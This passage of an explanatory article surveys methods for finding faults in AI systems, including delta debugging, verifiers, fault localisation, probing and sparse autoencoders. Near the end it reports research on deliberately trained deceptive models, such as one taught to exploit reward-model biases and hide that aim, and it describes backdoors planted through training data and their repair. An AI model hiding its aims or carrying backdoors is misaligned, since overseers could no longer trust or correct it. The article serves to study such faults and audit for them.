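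Group testing also assumes that the fault lies in a single part. The overdoses came from a mismatch between a tool that expected a new field name and a model that used the old one. If a tester puts the two into different halves, neither half fails, so simple halving can't locate the fault.

### Shrinking a failing input

An auditor who can't remove parts of the system can still remove parts of the input, and delta debugging automates this. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which applies the method to language model prompts, credits the basic algorithm, ddmin, to Zeller and Hildebrandt. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) traces the method to bug reports for the Mozilla browser, many of which contained long web pages or lists of user actions that were mostly irrelevant to the crash.

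The algorithm needs a failing input, a way to divide it into units, and a way to check whether the failure still occurs. It tries keeping only one block of units or removing one block, and uses smaller blocks when neither preserves the failure. It stops when the input is 1-minimal, which means the failure still occurs but would disappear if any single unit were removed.

Suppose a nurse sends the medication assistant a note with eight phrases:

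1. ward 6
2. female
3. aged 58
4. weight 220 lb
5. no allergies
6. normal kidneys
7. drug dosed at 2 mg/kg
8. tablets

The assistant recommends 440 mg when the right dose is 200 mg. We assume it asks for more information if the note lacks a weight or a dose per kilogram. ddmin proceeds as follows, leaving out combinations it has already tried.

| Phrases in the test | Does the assistant recommend 440 mg? | Phrases still in play |
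|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | No to both | All eight |
| 1–2, then 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 | No to all four | All eight |
| 3–8 | Yes | 3–8 |
| 3, 4, 7 and 8 | Yes | 3, 4, 7 and 8 |
| 3, 4, 7 and 8, each alone | No to all four | 3, 4, 7 and 8 |
| 4, 7 and 8 | Yes | 4, 7 and 8 |
| 4 and 8 | No | 4, 7 and 8 |
| 4 and 7 | Yes | 4 and 7 |

After 15 tests, ddmin has reduced the note to "weight 220 lb, drug dosed at 2 mg/kg". Both halves of the original note passed because the failure needs a phrase from each, so ddmin made progress by removing a small block and keeping the rest. For such a short note, deleting one phrase at a time would have taken only eight tests. ddmin is more useful on long inputs, where it can discard large irrelevant blocks at once.

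The shortened note still fails, but it contains more than the trigger. The drug phrase remains only because the assistant gives no dose without it. The auditor still has to make counterfactual edits, such as replacing "220 lb" with "100 kg", to learn that the unit matters. Shortening the note first leaves fewer of these edits to try.

The check has to be specific to the fault being traced. Suppose the assistant assumed a weight of 70 kg whenever the note gave none. It would then recommend 140 mg, which is also wrong. If the check counted any wrong dose as a failure, ddmin could delete the weight and return a minimal input for a different fault. Checking for 440 mg, or for 2.2 times the right dose, prevents this.

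Dividing the input into units can also be difficult. Deleting only one of a pair of brackets may make the input invalid, so a 1-minimal input can contain two useless brackets that the algorithm could only have removed together. *Semantics-based Automated Web Testing* (2015) points out that choosing suitable units often requires knowledge of the input's syntax. Earlier tools took this knowledge from a grammar or from examples. *AutoDiDact* (2026) infers the units from the failing input and the check. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) instead has a language model write the reducer, then passes the shortened input to a model that repairs ordinary software.

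Delta debugging can also reveal when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness* applies it to models that flag programs with security bugs. The algorithm shrinks a program for as long as the model keeps flagging it, and the tester then checks whether the shortened program still contains the bug. *Data-Driven AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (2021) gives an example in which a model still flagged the shortened program after the bug was gone. The model's F1 score, which combines missed bugs and false alarms, was 97 out of 100. An ordinary test would have counted its answer on the full program as correct, although something other than the bug was enough to produce it.

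The auditor can also search for the smallest change that makes a failure stop. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies this for monotone models, in which raising a feature can push the answer in only one direction. If a single feature out of d decides the answer, a search that changes one feature at a time may need a number of queries proportional to d. The paper's algorithm changes many features at once, so the number of queries grows only with log d, as in group testing, but it grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. There is also no reason to expect a chatbot to be monotone.

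### Proofs and counterexamples from verifiers

So far the auditor has needed a failing input to start from. Neural-network verification can find one. A verifier takes a network, a range for each input and a requirement on the outputs. Unless it runs out of time, it returns either a proof that the requirement holds everywhere in those ranges or a counterexample, an input in those ranges that violates the requirement.

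The standard test problems come from ACAS Xu, a system for preventing aircraft collisions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes its 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and gives a score to each of five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

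For example, one requirement is that the system must not advise "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn, when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The tester translates "close", "straight ahead" and "approaching" into ranges for the inputs. A counterexample is a point within those ranges where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The verifier can rule out counterexamples by proving that another score, such as the one for turning left, is lower throughout those ranges. To do this, it tries to show that the margin, the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for turning left, stays above zero.

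A toy network with one input x, between 0 and 2, shows how this works. Its margin is 2.5 + a − b, where a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 2x − 1) are the outputs of two neurons. Over the whole range, a is at least 0 and b is at most 3, so the margin is at least 2.5 + 0 − 3 = −0.5. This bound doesn't settle whether the margin can be negative, because it combines the value of a at x = 0 with the value of b at x = 2. The verifier then splits the range. For x between 0 and 1, b is at most 1, so the margin is at least 1.5. For x between 1 and 2, a is at least 1 and b is at most 3, so the margin is at least 0.5. Both bounds are positive, which proves that the margin is positive over the whole range. If the constant were 0.5 instead of 2.5, the margin at x = 2 would be −0.5, and x = 2 would be a counterexample.

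Real verifiers use tighter bounds and may need a huge number of splits. The 186 ACAS Xu problems come from ten requirements, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each. The original attempts to solve them took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 with about two minutes allowed for each, finding proofs for 139 and counterexamples for 47.

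Verifiers can also handle some much larger networks. The largest in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 18 problems, tools had to determine whether small changes to either one pixel or every pixel of an image could alter the label the network assigned. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved in all 18 cases that they could not.

Network size alone doesn't determine which problems a verifier can solve. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 problems, but none of the 68 provable ones about a control network with 275 parameters. Kaulen picked a set of 60 problems about image classifiers to include some that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. On this set, α,β-CROWN came first, solving 38 (63%).

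Language models are larger still, often with many billions of parameters, but the bigger obstacle is stating the requirement. "No harmful advice" isn't a range of input numbers and an inequality between outputs. The competition comes closest to language in a set of problems about two small networks that classify sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Variants of a sentence, with typos or different wording, are generated, and the network has to classify correctly every point in the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. A counterexample is therefore a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, so a developer may not be able to reproduce the failure by typing anything.

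In 2025 the organisers found some counterexamples that broke the requirement on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. In 2026 they reran every counterexample in a fixed software environment. Proofs are harder to check, and a tool with a bug can report a requirement as proved when it is false. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. A longer-term goal is to require the tools to output proofs that other software can check.

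A verifier can help find the trigger as well as individual counterexamples. An auditor can divide the input ranges into smaller boxes and run the verifier on each to get a proof or a counterexample, which maps where the requirement fails. For ACAS Xu, such a map might show that the failures occur only above a certain speed. For some networks, the tool NNV can compute the complete set of counterexamples. These methods require the network's weights, so an auditor with black-box access cannot use them.

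### Searching without the weights

An auditor without the weights can still search systematically for failures, which engineers call falsification. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, treats the network as a black box. It spreads sample inputs evenly over the allowed ranges, picks those with the most extreme outputs, and adjusts them to push the outputs further. It found 42 of the 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, but only 203 of 662 on the sentence classifiers. The classifiers have 30 inputs instead of five, which leaves far more space to search, and the time limit was 20 seconds instead of about two minutes.

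For a car or an aircraft, a failure is usually a sequence of events rather than a single input, so testers run the system in a simulator and control the disturbances, such as what a pedestrian does or how large a sensor's errors are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding disturbances that cause a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

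Searching works much better with a graded score than with a verdict. If a car drives by a pedestrian 3 metres away in one run and 1 metre away in another, both runs pass, but the second is closer to a collision. An optimiser can make small changes to the disturbances in the second run and keep those that shorten the distance, until the car hits the pedestrian. Srivastava's bounds for rare triggers don't rule this out, because in their worst cases nothing guides the search towards the trigger.

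A search that only minimises distance to failure may produce implausible accidents. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* therefore adds probability to the score. Let c(X) measure how close a sequence of disturbances X brings the run to a failure, with lower values meaning closer, and let p(X) be the probability of X. The search minimises c(X) − λp(X), where λ sets the weight given to probability. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian either after three independent sensor errors, each with a probability of 1 in 100, or after the pedestrian hesitates halfway across, which happens in 1 of 200 crossings. The first sequence has a probability of one in a million, and the second is 5,000 times as likely. Including p(X) favours the second, which a developer should normally investigate first.

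Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning for this search, so a program learns from rewards. At each moment of the simulation, the program chooses the next disturbance, and it gets a larger reward for failures that are more likely. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (Koren, 2021) presents a toolbox that can be applied to any autonomous system that has a simulator. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) tests a driving policy with related methods, at a crosswalk with one pedestrian and at a T-junction with several vehicles. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers such methods and others from several fields.

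The simulator gives the tester a failing case as a list of disturbances. Delta debugging can shorten this list, for example by showing that the collision still happens without the sensor errors. The tester also has to check that the simulator didn't cause the failure. If a simulated pedestrian moved in a way no person could, the developer would end up looking for a fault that doesn't matter on the road.

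### Grouping failures into subsets

When a test has produced many failures, an auditor can look for what they have in common before shrinking any of them. Failure-subset discovery searches for a group of inputs that people can describe and on which the system fails unusually often. Ajarra and Basu's maps of bias do this for fairness.

In the medication example, a program can group the 500 test patients by each recorded attribute and calculate each group's failure rate. Suppose all 60 patients with weights in pounds got a wrong dose. Patients over 90 kg also got wrong doses more often than average (20 of 100, against 12% overall), but only because a larger share of them had weights in pounds. No heavy patient with a weight in kilograms got a wrong dose. A group is useful for locating the defect if it has a high failure rate and covers most of the failures. Patients who are over 90 kg and have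 weights in pounds have a 100% failure rate too, but that group leaves out 40 of the 60 wrong doses.

A list of failures alone can't give these rates. For example, confusing pounds with kilograms accounted for over a quarter of the Pennsylvania wrong-weight reports, but that figure doesn't show how often a weight in pounds leads to an error, because nobody files a report when a dose is right.

Small groups can also look bad by chance. If every patient had a 12% chance of a wrong dose regardless of any attribute, a group of five would have three or more failures about 1.4% of the time. A program that examines 1,000 such groups would find about 14 with that many failures, and people could probably think of an explanation for each. The auditor should therefore write down the description of a suspicious group, collect new inputs that fit it, and test those. Images and free text may have no recorded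 attributes to sort by. A program can then group similar failing inputs, and a person or a language model can suggest what they share, but such a description needs testing even more than one based on recorded attributes.

### Training on counterexamples

A counterexample proves that a fault exists, but many causes may fit it. If the auditor can think of 16 explanations, deciding between them takes at least four more yes/no tests by the counting bound, and the right explanation may not be among the 16. Developers often skip this diagnosis and train the network on the counterexample, labeled with the correct answer. In counterexample-guided repair, they then search again, add any new counterexamples to the training data, and retrain, repeating until the search finds none or a verifier proves that none exist.

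The makers of the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition had searched boxes around sentences for points that the network got wrong, then trained it on those points. The verifiers still found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes (61%) and proved the other 418 safe, so training on the failures found by one search had left many others nearby. This doesn't show that the training was useless, because the competition had no version trained without it for comparison, and some of the counterexamples may correspond to no real sentence.

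Results on another set of networks suggest that the loop can succeed on small problems. Each network is meant to certify that a controller keeps a machine, such as a robot, within safe limits, and the requirement must hold for every state the machine could be in. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. The competition includes two versions for each task, one after initial training and one after further training, and the makers' software can use a verifier to guide training. Verifiers proved the requirement for 6 of the 12 networks and found counterexamples for the other 6. This split is consistent with further training having repaired every network, but Ladner and colleagues report only the totals, not which versions passed.

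A developer can also train against whole regions instead of single points. Certified training penalises a network for the worst possible output anywhere in a small box around each training image. This addresses the worry about patching a single case, but it can damage other behaviour. Kaulen trained the same type of classifier on small photographs with two box sizes. The network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value labelled 85% of ordinary photographs correctly, and was provably right throughout the box for 60%. For the network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, these figures were 58% and 35%. A repair test that only looked for remaining counterexamples would not detect the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

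*Data-Driven AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* proposes training a model on programs simplified with the help of delta debugging, so that it has less irrelevant code to learn from. This could help the medication assistant if the fault were in its network. Training on the single 440 mg case, however, might teach the network only that this patient should get 200 mg. Pairs of short notes that differ only in "220 lb" and "100 kg", with the same correct dose for both, would target the handling of units more directly.

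With a language model, the developer can't finish with a proof and has to test the repair on new cases whose weights, drugs and phrasings differ from those in the training examples.

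## Looking for the fault inside the network

Suppose the medication assistant's conversion tool works and the language model receives the correct weight of 100 kg but still recommends 440 mg. The fault is then in the network. To find which part causes it, an auditor with white-box access needs a method that connects wrong answers to the network activity that produces them.

### Ranking neurons by test results

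Software engineers use a simple method called spectrum-based fault localisation to turn pass/fail verdicts into locations. They run a program on many tests, record which lines of code run in each test, and look first at the lines that run mostly when a test fails. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) adapted the method to neural networks by recording which neurons are active in each test instead of which lines run. A neuron counts as active if its output is above a set threshold.

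One formula for the ranking, Ochiai, uses three counts for each neuron. Let a be the number of failing tests in which the neuron is active, b the number of failing tests in which it is inactive, and c the number of passing tests in which it is active. The neuron's score is

a / √((a + b)(a + c)).

Suppose 20 tests fail and 80 pass. A neuron that is active in 18 failing and 12 passing tests scores 18/√(20 × 30) = 0.73. A neuron that is active in all 20 failing tests scores only 20/√(20 × 100) = 0.45 if it is also active in all 80 passing tests.

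Eniser and colleagues also tried two other formulas. Tarantula divides the share of failing tests in which the neuron is active by the sum of that share and the same share for passing tests. D* divides a³ by b + c. The formulas can disagree badly, for example on a third neuron that is active in four failing tests and no passing ones.

| Neuron | Active in failing tests (of 20) | Active in passing tests (of 80) | Ochiai | Tarantula | D* |
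|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 417 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 4 |

Tarantula ranks neuron 3 first because it is never active when the network is right. D* ranks it last because it is inactive in 16 of the 20 failures, and Ochiai gives it the same score as the neuron that is always active. If the network has several faults, neuron 3 might be the best clue to one of them, but the counts alone don't show this.

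Eniser and colleagues tested the three formulas on small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). They took images that a network had classified correctly and altered the pixels slightly to raise the output of the most suspicious neurons. On one digit network, targeting the top ten neurons cut accuracy on the altered images to between 20% and 23%, depending on the formula, compared with 75% for ten random neurons. On one photograph network, accuracy was 16% with Ochiai's top ten neurons, 20% with Tarantula's and 90% with D*'s, compared with 79% for random neurons. On another photograph network, most of the neurons that D* ranked highest were in early layers, unlike those that Tarantula ranked highest.

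These results show that pushing certain neurons can cause new errors, but not that those neurons caused the original errors or that changing their weights would prevent any. For example, a neuron that responds to slanted strokes may be active in many failures simply because slanted digits are hard to read.

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, rank chains of neurons through successive layers instead of single neurons. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. But their method reached only 60.61% with a simpler procedure for activating the chain, so the detection rate seems to depend at least as much on how the tester alters the images as on which neurons the tester picks. The formulas give a ranking whether or not there is a bug, and Hashemifar et al. point out that a misclassification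 need not mean there is one, since no trained network is always right.

### Repairing the neurons at the top of the list

A better test of a ranking is to change the suspicious neurons and see whether the network improves. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image datasets. Some methods locate a few neurons and adjust their weights, some repair a layer, and some retrain the whole network, usually on better-chosen data. On average, accuracy rose by 0.17% with whole-network methods and fell by 0.50% with layer-level methods and by 1.01% with neuron-level methods.

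INNER, a neuron-level method, corrected about 22% of a network's mistakes on handwritten digits, but overall accuracy still fell by 1.3%, so it must have introduced more errors than it fixed. GenMuNN, which uses spectrum analysis to choose weights, left accuracy unchanged on three of the datasets tested. You et al. suggest that changing individual neurons disrupts the way neurons work together.

HUDD, one of the best methods in the comparison, uses the network's internal activity to choose training data. It computes a map of that activity for each failing image, groups similar maps, and retrains the network on new images that resemble typical members of each group. Its accuracy gains were among the top three on four of the five datasets, so internal activity can help repair a network even when nobody can identify a faulty neuron.

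The faults in this comparison were ordinary misclassifications, which may have no particular location in the network. Backdoors are a more promising target. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the network give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears in the image. An attacker usually plants it through the training data. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a method for repairing backdoors and two other kinds of defect. SHARPEN did benefit from localisation.

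To locate a backdoor, SHARPEN runs an image containing the attacker's pattern through both the faulty network and a clean one. It uses an approximation of SHAP to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output in each network, then takes the difference. A neuron that contributes 0.9 in the faulty network and 0.1 in the clean one is therefore more suspicious than one that contributes 2.0 in both. SHARPEN picks the layers with the largest average difference, then the neurons with the largest differences within those layers. An optimiser then searches for a combination of changes to only those neurons that disables the backdoor and keeps accuracy high.

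Changing the top-ranked neurons worked better than changing random or low-ranked ones, and accuracy on ordinary inputs typically fell by less than 2%. SHAP has the weaknesses that Bilodeau and colleagues proved, but here the ranking can be tested by whether the repair works. The larger limitation is that the procedure needs a clean network for comparison. An outside auditor will seldom have one, and a developer who has one could often just go back to it.

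### Faults in the training set-up

Sometimes the mistake is in the settings that shaped every neuron, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) looks for such mistakes by monitoring the network while it trains. In one example, a programmer asked on the website Stack Overflow why a network wasn't learning. The programmer had used an error measure unsuited to classification and left out the activation functions of two layers. The tool traced the problem to the second layer's weight updates in about two seconds or less. Of 40 faulty models, it detected 34 and located the fault in 21. The best of the checks built into Keras, a popular software library, detected 32, but none of the Keras checks located a fault.

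Later comparisons are less encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested four tools on 22 faulty models, 13 of which had planted faults. The best average recall (the share of true faults that a tool named) was 0.31, and the best average precision (the share of a tool's suggestions that were true faults) was 0.23. One tool, UMLAUT, told the user in 20 of the 22 cases to change the last layer's activation function to softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, even though the layer already used softmax in 73% of those cases.

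The scores were low partly because only one official fix per model counted as correct. Humbatova and colleagues searched for other fixes by changing one setting at a time, training each new version ten times, and keeping the versions that did at least as well as the official fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives per planted fault and 28 per real one. When they counted these as correct too, recall for the best tool, DeepFD, rose to 0.61 and its precision to 0.41. If a fault is anything one can change to remove the failure, then a single failure may have dozens of correct diagnoses.

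Language models can also do this kind of diagnosis by reading the training program. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) reports an average recall of 0.91 for GPT-4, now an old model. GPT-4 gave a list of possible causes for each fault, and a long list makes high recall easier. Kim and colleagues also found that trying settings at random often repaired a model better than the most advanced repair tool from software engineering.

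Faults described as real in this field need checking. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined five collections of supposedly real faults. Of the 305 faults they could assess, only 47 had realistic training data and matched the original bug report in code, fix and data. They tried to reproduce 90 faults, relaxing the conditions on data for some, and succeeded with 49. The nine real faults in Humbatova and colleagues' comparison were the only ones of 58 to pass a similar check. They came from the collection that DeepFD's developers had used to evaluate their tool, which may have favoured DeepFD.

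### Reading information with a probe

None of these methods shows what a group of neurons represents. A probe can test the narrower question of whether a particular property, such as the unit of a patient's weight, can be read from the activity at a particular layer.

To train one, an auditor might write 2,000 patient notes, half with weights in pounds and half in kilograms, and run the network on each. The auditor saves the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h, and uses 1,600 of the notes to fit a simple classifier,

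p = σ(w·h + b),

where w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for pounds and close to 0 for kilograms. The network's own weights stay fixed. The auditor then measures the probe's accuracy on the other 400 notes, where guessing would get about half right, and repeats the exercise at other layers to see where the unit becomes readable and where it disappears.

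Patients' weights are usually larger numbers in pounds, so a probe could score well using only the size of the number. The auditor can prevent this by writing the notes with the same range of numbers for both units, even if this makes some of the patients implausible.

High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network uses it. For example, a layer might hold only two numbers, u and m, where u is 1 for pounds and 0 for kilograms, and m is the weight as the nurse typed it. For a drug dosed at 2 mg per kilogram, the rest of the network computes the dose as 2 × m. A probe can read the unit from u with perfect accuracy, but the dose doesn't depend on u. This network has the fault the auditor is looking for, yet someone who looked only at the probe's score might conclude that it handles units well.

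Low accuracy isn't conclusive either, because the network may store the property in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

Another difficulty is knowing which property a probe or neuron tracks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be either masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training text all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the translation masculine might then respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to a statement that the person is a man, which would be fine. The training text can't show which, because the two always occur together, so an auditor has to write sentences in which only one of them is present.

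### Testing whether the network uses the information

Activation patching tests use directly, by copying activity from one run of the network into another. A version called causal tracing, designed to find where a language model stores a fact, works like this for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activity at every word and layer. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
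2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one word and one layer, replace the activity with the saved activity from the normal run. Let the later layers continue from there.
4. Record how much of the lost probability comes back, then do the same for every other word and layer.

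The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" with the saved activity restored, minus its probability in the noisy run. If restoring the activity at one point raised the probability to 0.45, the effect would be 0.449, or about 49% of the probability the noise had removed. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, so the method locates a region of the network rather than a single layer.

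For the medication assistant, the auditor can use a counterfactual edit instead of noise. The auditor runs the note once with "100 kg" and once with "220 lb", then copies activity from the first run into the second, one position at a time. If copying the activity at the nurse's number in layers 10 to 14 changes the answer from 440 mg to 200 mg, something in that activity determines the dose. In the toy network, copying u would change nothing and copying m would correct the dose, so patching would show which of the two affects the dose, which the probe could not. The auditor would have to copy u and m separately, because copying the whole layer would only show that the error passes through it.

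### Whether finding a mechanism helps to change it

Hase and colleagues tested whether the layers that tracing identifies as holding a fact are the best place to change it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. They first traced each fact, then replaced it with a false one using ROME, an editing method that alters the weights of one layer, for example to make the model place a Madrid university in Sweden. They repeated the edit at nine layers.

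They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. An edit that took the probability from 0.02 to 0.98 would score 0.96/0.98, or 98%. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in these scores. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change.

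Tracing explained little even when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. ROME's results alone might have left tracing little to explain, since its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left room for tracing to help, but tracing explained at most a further 3.2%. The link was clearest in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which they edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Even there, a developer would have done better to ignore the tracing results and edit an early-to-middle layer every time.

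Tracing finds where a fact is in the network during a normal run, but an edit may be most effective somewhere else. One proposed explanation is that a language model builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

If a developer changes a suspected layer and the failure stops, the suspicion may still be wrong, because the same change might have worked in other layers too. To support a claim about location, the developer has to make comparable changes elsewhere and show that they work less well. Sun and colleagues did this when they compared top-ranked neurons with random ones. A developer who only wants the failure to stop can skip the comparison, but then shouldn't report that the fault was in that layer.

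The experiment covered only short factual statements and two fairly small language models, and overwriting a correct fact is different from mending a faulty computation. A unit conversion might depend more on one place in the network than a fact about Madrid does. Still, later work doesn't suggest that internal methods have become the natural choice for changing a language model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

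Together with the results for image networks, this suggests that locating a mechanism helps most when the fault is a compact addition to an otherwise working network, as a backdoor may be, and the developer has something clean to compare it with. It helps less when the behaviour is spread over many layers or when many different changes would fix it.

### Splitting activity into features

Probes and patching both require the auditor to have a suspicion first. Sparse autoencoders can suggest one, because they split a layer's activity into features without anyone saying in advance what to look for. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form. If x is the layer's activity, the encoder computes

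f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and each number in f is the strength of one feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activity as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x, and penalises the use of many features at once. A typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% active on any input.

Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features, pointing in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity (3, 4) from the first two features with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. The penalty on total strength favours using the third, because the total is then 5 instead of 7. If a concept such as "weight in pounds" tends to push the activity in one direction, the penalty therefore encourages the autoencoder to give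 that direction its own feature.

The features come without names. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what those texts have in common. One feature might respond to "integral" and "algebra", another to misspellings such as "freind". Because there are so many features, researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another score them.

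Both steps can go wrong. Two features may split a concept arbitrarily, so that, for example, each responds to some mathematical terms and neither to all. Other features respond to texts with nothing in common. A label can also miss what the texts share, such as a common ending or topic. Kim and colleagues built software that helps experts tell these failures apart, partly by comparing labels from several language models. Agreement between the models is useful evidence, but they may share biases, so a person still has to check.

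In a hypothetical repair of the medication assistant, an auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on the layers where patching changed the answer. The auditor finds a feature that is much stronger in the 60 failing runs, all of which gave weights in pounds, than in the other 440. A language model labels the feature "numbers typed by the user", which suggests the network is using the nurse's figure instead of the tool's.

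The auditor then sets the feature to zero and reruns everything. Of the 60 failing cases, 51 now get the right dose. Setting other features of similar strength to zero corrects only one or two, so the location seems to matter. But nine of the 440 patients who had been getting the right dose now get a wrong one, because the nurse also types in the dose per kilogram, and the same feature helps carry that number. The total is now 18 wrong doses in 500, or 3.6%, down from 12%, but the assistant would still fail an audit that allows 1%. The finding is more useful as a diagnosis, because the developer now knows to train the model on cases where the nurse's figure and the tool's figure differ.

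Some repairs have followed this pattern. Lee and colleagues cite Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders for computer code. Its developers improved a language model's results on a task involving regular expressions (patterns for searching text) by adjusting the related features. Lee and colleagues also cite an X-ray model for knee arthritis that estimates medical concepts chosen by experts, then bases its assessment on them. Its results improved significantly when experts corrected those estimates. The fault is easy to find in such a model only because it was designed around named concepts from the start.

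More often, according to Lee and colleagues, features aren't dependable enough for debugging. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, as in the made-up repair, or may work on one input and fail on a very similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no good way to choose between them. In one case they describe, researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. An auditor who finds a feature on test conversations therefore has to check it again on the kind of text the system will process in use.

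### The case for actionable interpretability

Orgad and colleagues think interpretability research needs a standard for judging results more than it needs new methods. They call a result actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They also ask how precisely the researchers describe the action and how well they have tested it. For example, they say that finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" doesn't help a developer debug. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

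Under their checklist, researchers should carry out the proposed action themselves, on large models and realistic data, and show that it beats standard alternatives without harming other abilities. For the medication assistant, an obvious alternative is to add one sentence to the model's instructions telling it to use the weight from the tool. If that corrected 58 of the 60 doses and spoiled none of the others, the developer would have little reason to change a feature.

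Lee and colleagues make a similar request in more scientific terms. They want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new failures. Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez co-wrote both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent support. Orgad and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives and lack of access to commercial models' weights, while Lee and colleagues spend more time on the unreliability of the methods.

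The editing experiments support the concern about methods. Hase and colleagues had access to GPT-J's weights and a specific goal, choosing which layer to edit, but tracing gave them almost no help. Orgad and colleagues still count ROME among the field's well-tested successes, because it builds on findings about how language models store facts and does change what the model says. A method can therefore meet their standard even though the tracing behind it is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

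## Experiments with deliberately planted defects

An auditor who identifies the habit behind a set of bad answers, or the feature that produces them, usually can't check the diagnosis, because nobody has a list of a deployed model's true faults. Researchers get around this by deliberately training a fault into a model and giving it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. The researchers can then mark each finding right or wrong and compare auditing tools. Such a model is called a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology.

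Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an early version in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. Contests like this are hard to repeat because a team can't play again once it has learned the aim. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, therefore replaces the teams with an investigator agent, an AI model that questions another model with a set of tools and reports what it finds. The agent found the same hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%.

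### AuditBench

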